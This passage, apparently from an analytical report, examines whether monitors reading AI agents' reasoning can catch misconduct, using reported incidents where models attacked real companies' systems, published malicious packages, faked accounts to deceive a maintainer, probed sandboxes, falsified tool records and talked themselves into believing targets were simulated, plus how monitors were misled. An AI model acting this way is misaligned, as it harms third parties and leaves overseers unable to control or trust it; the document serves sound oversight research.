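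A monitor can also be misled when a model voices a doubt and then stops, because the model may not usually stop in that situation. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model lost its target because the evaluation environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the real internet, decided it was a replica and broke into an unrelated party's system. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

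The absence of stated doubts in a trace is weak evidence that the model saw no problem, as a case involving Claude Opus 4.7 shows. Its task was to break into a fictional company's chat application, but it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that. It wrote that the website and the users were real. In re-runs of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. Asked directly whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not. The model could evidently work out that it lacked permission when asked these follow-up questions, but it is unknown whether it had represented this during the attack.

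### How much does silence tell a monitor?

Let *v* be the chance that a model writes down an objection it has represented internally, and suppose for simplicity that it never writes one it has not represented. By Bayes' rule, finding no objection in the trace multiplies the odds that the model represented one by 1 − *v*. If the odds were even beforehand, this lowers the probability from 50% to about 9% when *v* is 0.9, but only to about 47% when *v* is 0.1.

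Nobody seems to have measured *v* for agents' doubts about permission, but studies of other influences suggest it can be low. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is one of several studies that give models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. According to Bürger and colleagues, such studies have found that answers depended strongly on a hint or bias that the trace rarely mentioned. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the models in these tests did not need their traces, so the trace could be a justification for an answer the model had already computed. Traces should become monitorable when the model does need them.

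Bürger and colleagues designed their medical experiment to test that claim. As with the patient's sex, the traces almost never mentioned the influence of a clinical attribute, even though it affected at least 24% of the correct answers for which the model needed its trace. The researchers found monitoring failures in four models from two families.

Bürger and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a model needs its trace with a scale. At the lowest level, the model doesn't need the trace. At the next, it needs the trace to reach the answer, but the detail being monitored can enter in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). Higher up, the model can't process the detail separately from its written reasoning, but the detail may only slightly influence many steps. At the top, the model has to spend a long stretch of tokens mainly on that detail.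 Bürger and colleagues found failures at every level except the top one, which they did not test. They expect traces to become monitorable there, as long as the model has not learned to control or obscure its reasoning.

Recognising that a server belongs to somebody else may take very little computation, so many doubts about permission are probably near the bottom of this scale. Planning a long attack takes much more, so a trace should be a better guide to what an agent is planning than to whether it had misgivings. Even a good monitorability score would not show whether a detail influenced a particular answer, because re-running a model with and without the detail only measures how often it matters across many answers.

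Korbak and colleagues (2025), including several OpenAI researchers, made an influential case for reading traces anyway. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, their paper described the trace as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. The paper also distinguished tasks that need written reasoning from those that do not. There is good evidence that traces are valuable. Bürger and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues' monitors caught cheating on coding tasks with high reliability, and that Emmons and colleagues measured perfect or nearly perfect monitorability when the model had to reason in writing about what the monitor was looking for. A monitor may therefore catch a written plan even if it misses many doubts that the agent never writes down.

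### How developers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each test, one model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. A grader supplies the correct answer.

The suite covers the three properties that Bürger and colleagues distinguish. To test influence, the researchers ask the monitor whether, for example, an added hint affected the answer. For process, they use tasks that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and ask which steps the model took. For outcome, they ask about something they can check, such as whether the model's code cheats.

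The summary score combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses the same suite, defines the g-mean as the geometric mean of the two. OpenAI reports its square:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything or flags nothing. One that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags at random scores at most 0.25 on average. The score does not depend on how rare the behaviour is, so it is useful for comparing models but is a poor guide to how many false alarms a monitor will raise in practice.

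OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those limited to actions and output, which strongly supports Korbak and colleagues' position. Models were also generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer traces.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

On these tests, a monitor reading only the trace did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the overall gap came from Astra's shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

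That comparison helps to explain the fall, but it is of little use to a deployed monitor. Users set the model's reasoning effort, not the length of its trace, and at medium effort Astra scored lower on almost every test. Two tests, including one on destructive actions, also showed a gap when the traces were equally long. In both, a change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its trace contained what looked like an independent reason for them.

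A monitor that read only the actions worked better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. In another, both models carried out a forbidden side task, and Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done. A higher monitorability score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more open about what it does.

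Astra also needs its trace less than Sol does. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take humans up to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This moves more tasks towards the bottom of Bürger and colleagues' scale, where the trace is least likely to be informative to a monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with Astra's release, states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. It adds that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, which it sometimes managed to do, and that Astra is better aligned overall.

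The first qualification applies to the evasion but not to the whole decline, since Astra also scored lower in tests where it wasn't told to hide anything. To support the second, OpenAI cites several alignment tests, including a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A better-behaved model would receive fewer flags, but so might a model that is harder to read. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the trace. It also promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but does not specify the limit.

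### Would monitors have stopped Anthropic's incidents?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. None of these monitors had been in use on these runs when the incidents happened. The results allow a rare comparison of monitors on unstaged misconduct.

| Monitor | Can it block an action? | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
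| Cyber classifiers | Yes | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | Yes | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, with the reasoning | No | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | No | About 50% of actions flagged | Nothing flagged | Not reported |

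Anthropic also has newer live monitors that block attempts to escape a sandbox. It reports that they reliably catch these behaviours but gives no rates. Because it built the monitors to detect this kind of failure, their success is weaker evidence that they will catch the next incident, which may look different.

The cyber classifiers are meant to stop people from using Claude to hack. They would have ended all three sessions, since one flagged turn is enough. But they triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, because these described a hacking exercise. They would have blocked the assignment along with the misconduct. For this reason, Anthropic uses neither the classifiers nor auto mode in cyber evaluations.

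Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, is closer to what an unattended agent needs. A classifier checks each proposed tool call before the call runs, unless a rule explicitly allows it. If the classifier denies the call, the agent receives the reason and can choose a different action. In a limited number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was denied again. After three denials in a row, the program prompts the user to decide whether to approve the action, which only helps if a user is there.

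The 7% for the internal research model looks hopeless, but an attack takes many steps. If an attack needed 20 actions and auto mode independently denied each with a chance of 7%, it would deny at least one of them in

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%

of attacks. The research model also rarely tried to continue its attack after a denial. However, the denials were probably not independent. Anthropic suspects that the classifier let so much through because its instructions told it not to block intended parts of a hacking exercise, and this run looked like one. An error with a single cause can affect every step of an attack, and Anthropic concludes that auto mode might not have reliably prevented the harm.

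### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

Anthropic's offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read the transcript, then applies a second filter. It is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions. It would probably have missed the most serious of the three incidents, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the agent's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

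The people at Anthropic who first read the run also accepted the model's account, then later changed their diagnosis. A claim that the internet is simulated is hard to reject from the trace alone, especially when the prompt appears to support it. The monitor needed to check the claim against the certificates, the payment pages and the rest of the output instead of accepting it as background information.

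By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model identified the harm in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the user messages, tool calls or tool results, perhaps because it is hard to tell from these alone that anybody had been harmed. Telling the monitor to ignore the reasoning would have let it catch the other incident but miss this one.

A developer could run both versions of the monitor and raise an alarm if either flags the run. On these transcripts, the combination would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each version wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, the pair would wrongly flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Anthropic's assessment does not give false-alarm rates for either version, so the net benefit is unclear. The company plans to make its offline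 monitoring more robust to biased reasoning, and in the meantime runs an extra classifier aimed at incidents like these.

According to OpenAI, whether a monitor needs to read a model's reasoning depends on the type of misconduct. Its tests suggest that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. But if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions may look exactly like an honest failure, and only the reasoning might reveal the difference. The clinic agent from the earlier examples falls in between. A monitor can tell from a log that the agent used another team's password, but not whether it had read a message granting permission, misread one or never looked.

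### Can AI readers be trusted?

Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts. These readers tended to side with the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, as a draft with a harmless-sounding description, to a private Hugging Face repository. The AI reader that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

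The investigators had a second AI reader review the behaviour. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and might also have had it from the repository's owner. But the board had no authority to approve anything. Adding a second reader of the same kind evidently does not always correct the first one's bias, and here it made the account even more charitable to the agent.

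The AI readers also made more ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check by hand because neither the analysis nor the transcripts were easy to understand. Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the readers. They saw no specific case of it, but some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the readers.

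The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they had only six days, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the realistic alternative to an unreliable AI reader was to leave most of the record unread. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

These cases suggest that an AI reader should answer narrow, checkable questions, such as which system a command contacted and who owned that system, before it reads the agent's explanation. They don't show how often AI readers side with an agent.

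### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January.

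Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same company in four of them. If each run counts as one transcript, the second stage was looking for about one transcript in 1.3 million. Suppose that the reader wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless transcripts. It would have raised

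9,200,000 × 0.001 = 9,200

false alarms alongside at most seven real ones. If a person took half an hour to check each alarm, that would be 4,600 hours of work, or more than two years for one full-time reviewer. For even half of the alarms to be real, the reader could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless transcript in 1.3 million. On OpenAI's g-mean² scale, by contrast, a reader that caught every case and wrongly flagged 0.1% would score 0.999.

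Searching for stated doubts would be even harder. A program can look for public internet addresses with little computation, but a doubt like "Nobody asked for this" can be worded in many ways, and harmless runs contain doubts too.

The wider search found the known incidents again, including the Mythos 5 run that would have got past the offline monitor. This is reassuring, but Anthropic designed the search after it had found those incidents. The first stage would also discard misconduct that left no sign of internet access, such as damage inside a company's own systems. Developers can't tell from the cases a search like this finds how many it misses, but they could estimate the number by planting transcripts of known misconduct in the collection and counting how many the search returns.

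### What it costs to halt on every doubt

A monitor that reads only finished transcripts cannot prevent the actions they record. The simplest way to intervene during a run would be to stop the agent whenever it writes a doubt and ask a person to decide.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents a day, each agent takes 500 actions, and the agents state a doubt before 1% of those actions. A rule that halts an agent at every doubt would cause 5,000 halts a day. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to decide each case, the company would need about 100 reviewers working eight hours each, and every halted agent would be idle while it waited. Most of the doubts would concern harmless steps or questions the agent was about to settle by itself. Reviewers who approve thousands of harmless steps are likely to approve the occasional harmful one too.

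The rule may also fail to separate dangerous runs from safe ones. OpenAI's system card reports results from AISI's simulated hacking exercises with Astra. In a subset of runs that AISI judged more likely to lead Astra out of scope, Astra considered scope in its reasoning 100% of the time and often went ahead anyway. A monitor that flagged every mention of scope in those runs would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, for a g-mean² of 0.

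If developers applied the rule during training as well, it would discourage the agent from writing doubts, much as grading the reasoning would.

It would take less work to use a doubt to decide how closely to check the next action. The monitor could log a doubt the agent states before reading a public web page, but hold the action if the agent states the same doubt before publishing a package. OpenAI's production monitor already sorts what it finds by priority, and only the most urgent issues trigger a page to the security team. Sorting adds another step that can go wrong.

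### The cost of reading afterwards

The Mythos 5 run, with nearly 1,900 actions, gives some idea of how quickly a reviewer would have to respond. Anthropic reports that the runs in its incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If that range covers the Mythos 5 run, the agent acted once every 19 to 65 seconds on average.

The model first published its package at around action 1,395 and began collecting credentials at around action 1,456. At that pace, a reviewer who received an alert when the package went up and responded an hour later would probably have been too late to prevent the theft.

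The reasoning gave much earlier warning. By action 82, Mythos 5 had settled on its plan and written that carrying it out on the real PyPI would be wrong. It uploaded the package more than 1,300 actions later, which on the same assumptions is between 7 and 24 hours. A person who read the trace during that time and was not persuaded by the talk of a simulation could have ended the run before anyone installed the package. A monitor that looked only for a malicious upload would have had to block it at the last moment. But one run can't show how often an agent's reasoning gives this much warning.

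Offline reading can take much longer than a few hours. The January attack by the early version of Opus 4.6 came to light only in August. After seven months, Anthropic could still notify the party affected, tell the public and look for causes in the model's training, but it could not limit the damage.

### What an investigator needs from the record

To judge what part a doubt played, an investigator needs the agent's raw reasoning and the order of events as well as the stated doubt. AISI did not have the raw reasoning for its own incident. The order of events is usually clear within a single transcript, but when agents influence one another, an investigator has to establish it across transcripts. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against exact times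 that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls.

To find out how much of the record they had, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, however, so they estimate that they saw only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps could include places where an agent stated a doubt or dropped one.

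An investigator also cannot assume that the record of actions is accurate. Agents had falsified tool records in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but more sophisticated falsification would be harder to detect. Logs that agents cannot reach, such as those of the company they attacked, are useful for checking both the actions and the reasoning.

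Finally, resampling requires a working copy of the model and the exact text that came before the doubt. Anthropic had both for Mythos 5 and also published the transcript, so outsiders could at least check its interpretation of it. OpenAI locked away the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was an understandable precaution, but keeping such a model available for re-runs in a sealed environment could let researchers find out whether its doubts ever affected its actions.

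## What makes a doubt more likely to stop an agent?

Anthropic still had the models from its incidents, so it could change one detail of a transcript and count how often the agent continued its attack. Different changes made different models more likely to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but almost never asked whether it had permission to attack it. The internal research model usually said that it would leave real systems alone but was poor at recognising them.

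### Saying what is off limits

Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on its fictional target before it found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted an account. When Anthropic interrupted the attack with questions, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and operating. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

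That last figure is high for an agent deleting accounts. By the threshold used earlier for Mythos 5, an agent with a 25% chance of attacking an uninvolved company is justified in continuing only if the harm would be less than three times the benefit.

Anthropic then re-ran the model with one addition to the transcript at a time and measured how often it acted against the real company:

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
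|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 48, so Anthropic probably ran each version 48 times. If so, the domain record made a difference of one run, while the notice reduced the number of runs with any contact from 33 to 11.

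The domain record tests whether more evidence that the company is real would stop the model. Anthropic expected no effect because the model already believed the company was real. The notice tests whether raising the question of permission, which the model rarely raised itself, would stop it. The notice is also evidence that the system is real, but the domain record changed almost nothing, so the drop almost certainly came from the notice's statement about access.

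The operator's note worked even better, but it was more strongly worded and came from the user, whom the model has more reason to obey than a banner on a system it is attacking. The experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the source.

In July, Anthropic suggested that its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in and out of scope. The results for Opus 4.7 support this, but tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a clear prompt does not always stop an agent. These tests, which AISI published on 28 September, simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, Astra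 attacked even though the instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment. It sometimes reasoned that a step was out of scope but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

The second excuse suggests that a rule may work better if it refers directly to the system the agent has found. A list of permitted systems rules out others only by implication, so the agent has to work out each time that a system is off limits. The notice that held back Opus 4.7 was about the specific system it had encountered. But these are different models in different tests, and the agents in ExploitGym broke an explicit rule about which flaw to use.

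A scope statement at the start of a long run may be much less effective than the same statement just before a risky action, even if no summary ever removes it. Reminders of scope lost their effect within a few turns in the Opus 4.7 and internal research model incidents, as they had with Mythos 5.

### Establishing that the target is real

The internal research model was the only model in Anthropic's incidents that ended its own attack. In July, Anthropic took this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond more appropriately. In later re-runs, however, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome looks lucky.

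Anthropic tested separately how the evidence and the model's reasoning affected the decision to stop. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one or made other identifying details look fake. Anthropic then restored the evidence and wrote the first words of the model's reasoning itself, a technique called prefilling. The model backed off in every re-run when the opening asserted that the situation was real, in none when it asserted that the internet was simulated, and in 14% when it was neutral. The neutral result suggests that prefilling has some effect whatever the wording, so the fairest measure of the effect of asserting that the situation was real is the difference between 14% and 100%.

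In the blackmail experiments, doubts that researchers wrote into the trace had almost no effect, which looks like the opposite result. But those doubts were mostly open questions, such as whether an approach was right, whereas the prefilled statement settled a question on which the model's objection depended. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

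After its original target disappeared, the model used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. Some of the evidence was misleading. For instance, a well-known public storage folder was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. Separate instances of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, whereas the original model had labelled only 31% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. Telling an agent to check its surroundings is therefore not enough if the agent has a reason to prefer one answer.

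When a questioner pointed out its bias, the model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real. But Mythos 5 usually became more certain that it was in a simulation when challenged. A sceptical question in the middle of a run may therefore help with one model and fail with another of similar ability.

Even conclusive evidence stopped only part of the behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation and showed the model only unambiguous signs that the targets were real, it never attacked them, but it always started looking for others it could treat as simulated. It treated the original targets as real but kept the goal that had led it to seek a target. During a long run, such an agent could reach the convenient conclusion that a target is simulated each time it encounters a new system.

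The same point applies to how often an agent will stop by itself. The 5.5% covers up to ten actions. If every further stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it had stopped would pass 50% after about 130 actions:

1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 52%.

If the agent acted on the same mistaken belief in every stretch, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth, but an agent can do a lot of damage in 130 actions either way.

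In AISI's study, Mythos 5 kept attacking even after the researchers told it that its target was real. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the model almost never considered whether its actions might be harmful. A fact can support an objection only if the model connects the two, and Mythos 5 apparently seldom did so unless asked.

### Giving the agent a way out

The internal research model could no longer complete its task after its assigned target went offline. Anthropic replayed the run with one change to the instructions. The model could now use a command to end the task without penalty if it believed a failure in the environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason.

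The model took this option within four turns in 100% of the replays that started when it discovered that its target was down, and within ten turns in 40% of those that started when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real. The earlier offer worked better, perhaps because the model had not yet found anything else to attack. At that stage it could also quit simply because the target was gone, without having to work out whom it might harm.

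The experiment combines a command, a statement of when to use it and a promise of no penalty, and any one of these might account for most of the effect. But without the offer, the same model went on to break into a stranger's system, so at least part of its persistence came from having no accepted way to stop.

The January incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows what can happen when an agent tries to abort a task and can't. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the evaluation software incorrectly. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts it explored the network, found a password on a third party's machine, and used it to gain administrator access. It collected more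 credentials and read one person's private information before it ran out of tokens.

This model had hardly any of the doubts that should have stopped it. It never questioned its authorisation, and only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that the target might be unrelated to the exercise. It also never called its environment simulated, which was Mythos 5's excuse. The model did want to quit, for the practical reason that it could not succeed, so a working quit command would probably still have prevented the attack.

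A way to quit is less useful when the agent can succeed by breaking a rule. The clinic agent that has found another team's password could use it to finish the task, so an instruction to quit when the task is impossible might never apply. It needs somebody to tell it whether it may use the password. Anthropic's experiments gave agents a way to end the task but nobody to ask, so they are only indirect evidence that having someone to ask would help.

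Access to a person can resolve an agent's doubt only if that person has the authority to decide and the agent won't act without their approval. On the message board in the Hugging Face attack, the answers came from another agent, which vetoed a polite email but encouraged a break-in. In the inbox experiment, some agents acted without waiting for a reply.

### Do newer models stop more often?

Anthropic also ran seven other models through the simulated hacking exercises in which Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 31% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%.

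That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but rates have not fallen steadily from model to model. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%. Mythos 5's rate was unusually high, and the two newest models fall between it and the older ones.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they stated that the environment was simulated. They were right. If a model has good grounds to think that nobody can be hurt, attacking a fake company is less worrying, though it may still break the instructions. But a model that always finds a reason to call its target fake would also be right in every simulation. Suppose that a model never does serious harm after concluding that its target is real. Its risk on the real internet is then

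P(harm | real) = P(says "simulated" | real) × P(harm | says "simulated", real).

A simulated test measures how often a model correctly says "simulated" and how often it then does harm. The same test result can correspond to very different rates of harm in the real world. For example, a model might say "simulated" in 60% of simulated runs and act harmfully in half of those, so its rate of harm in the test is 30%. If it would mistake the real internet for a simulation only 2% of the time, and then act harmfully as often as it did in the test, its real rate of harm would be 1%. If it says "simulated" 60% of the time whatever the evidence, its real rate would be 30%.

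Knowing about the simulation could also make a model behave better, if it recognises that its behaviour is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. A simulation can therefore make a model look worse than it is when it acts harmfully, or better when it shows restraint.

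Anthropic's replays of the actual incidents avoid part of this problem because the evidence in those transcripts came from the real internet. Anthropic gave different models the text leading up to a harmful step and let each take one turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of samples, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in 100%. At the point where the internal research model had turned to its neighbours' systems, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 82% of samples and Opus 5 in just under half.

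Mythos 5.1 was also the model most likely to recognise beforehand that the systems were real, doing so in about 65% of answers on the Mythos 5 transcript and 79% on the internal research model's. This is better evidence of improvement than the simulation because a wrong claim about simulation would count against the model. The evidence is still limited because each model had only one turn to continue a run it had not started, and a model that holds back once may carry on later. At the point where the internal research model had originally stopped, Mythos 5.1 backed off within ten turns only about 14% of the time, though this was the highest rate of any model.

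Anthropic saw a larger improvement in tests outside cybersecurity. In software and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tests were also simulations. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to escape, but its chart shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

### Training a model to reason from rules

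Anthropic attributes these improvements partly to better training environments, including the ones that reward a model for accepting failure. Another method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to recall the relevant rules and reason from them before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the method began with the observation that reasoning models respond more safely when the prompt includes a safety policy. But including every policy makes the prompt very long.

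The method therefore teaches the model the policy during training. A strong reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant rules and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. Developers then train a second model, or the same one, to produce that trace and answer from the request alone, so the trained model has to learn which rules apply and how to use them. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the next stage and calls the original method's performance on safety tasks convincing.

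In a training example for the clinic agent, the agent could first write "Nobody mentioned this password," then cite the rule that access needs the owner's permission, conclude that it doesn't have that permission, and message the user. Unlike outcome-based training, this also teaches the model what should follow an objection.

The lesson may not always hold in a long run. The second paper proposes *Adaptive Safe Context Learning* because, in its view, this kind of supervised training gives the rules and the analysis that follows them the same importance. A model could learn to recite rules fluently without getting much better at applying them. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) discusses evidence that safety training can be surprisingly shallow, including that some models become less inclined to refuse at the very end of their reasoning. Better reasoning about rules would not be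 enough to prevent this late change.

Tests of such training face the same difficulty as Anthropic's simulations. A model that has learned to reason about rules may also be more likely to notice when it is being tested on them. To show that the training works, a tester would need to compare cases where the model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't, and unsuspecting cases may become hard to find as models improve.

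### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

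Having a user available evidently did not guarantee that GPT-6.1 Astra would consult them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a task without the user's permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. The model was intended for products such as ChatGPT and Codex, where there is normally a user to ask.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it left the alignment environments out of Mythos 5's training. Persistence and respect for limits are hard to separate in training because a blocked action looks much the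 same to an agent whether the cause is a fault or a deliberate restriction.

The press reports don't include rates for any of this, or how often GPT-6.1 Astra wrote down a doubt before it exceeded its scope. The decision is evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the problem, but not of what caused it. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and continue refining the model.

### Requiring approval

Clear scope, settled facts, a way out and better training all make the agent less likely to attempt a forbidden action. An approval requirement can stop the action even if the agent attempts it. When the agent requests an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, the system does not carry it out until an authorised person agrees. This requirement applies whether the agent objected, talked itself out of an objection or never had one.

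In the earlier example of a run with 100 independent opportunities, a doubt that cut the chance of a forbidden action to 2% each time still left an 87% chance of at least one. If an approval step also blocks nine out of ten attempts, the chance per opportunity falls to 0.2%, and the chance over the whole run is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Without the doubt, the agent would attempt the action at 20% of its opportunities. The approval step alone would let the action through at 2% of opportunities, which again gives an 87% chance that it happens at least once during the run. An imperfect approval step is therefore no reason to stop training agents to act on their doubts.

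Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code twice, and only one attempt needed another person's approval. The model could upload its package to PyPI without approval because PyPI doesn't review packages before they are published. In AISI's tests, it needed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code. Scientific American reports that the model created false accounts to support its request, but the maintainer rejected the code. The model's belief that the people around it were part of a simulation did not affect the maintainer's decision. This was only one alert maintainer, though, and the false accounts show that an agent may try to deceive the person whose approval it needs.

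The approver therefore needs some information from a source other than the agent. For example, a request to "clean up duplicate files" should come with a list of the files and their owners, taken from the storage system. This matters more if models describe their own work inaccurately, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The requirement also has to be somewhere the agent can't change or avoid. Summer Yue's instruction that OpenClaw wait for her permission existed only in the conversation, where the agent could lose or ignore it. If her email provider had let the agent label messages but not delete them, losing or ignoring the instruction would have mattered much less. A rule in the agent's own harness can also fail if the agent has another route to the same system. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume using access unrelated to its task, so a check at the cloud provider would have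 been safer than one on the agent's usual commands.

Approval takes time and attention. If one in 1,000 of the 500,000 actions that the company's 1,000 agents take each day needed approval, and each decision took ten minutes, the company would need about ten reviewers, compared with about 100 if it halted an agent at every stated doubt. Agents would still have to wait, and one that asks for permission at eleven at night may do nothing until the next morning, which removes much of the reason for running it unattended.

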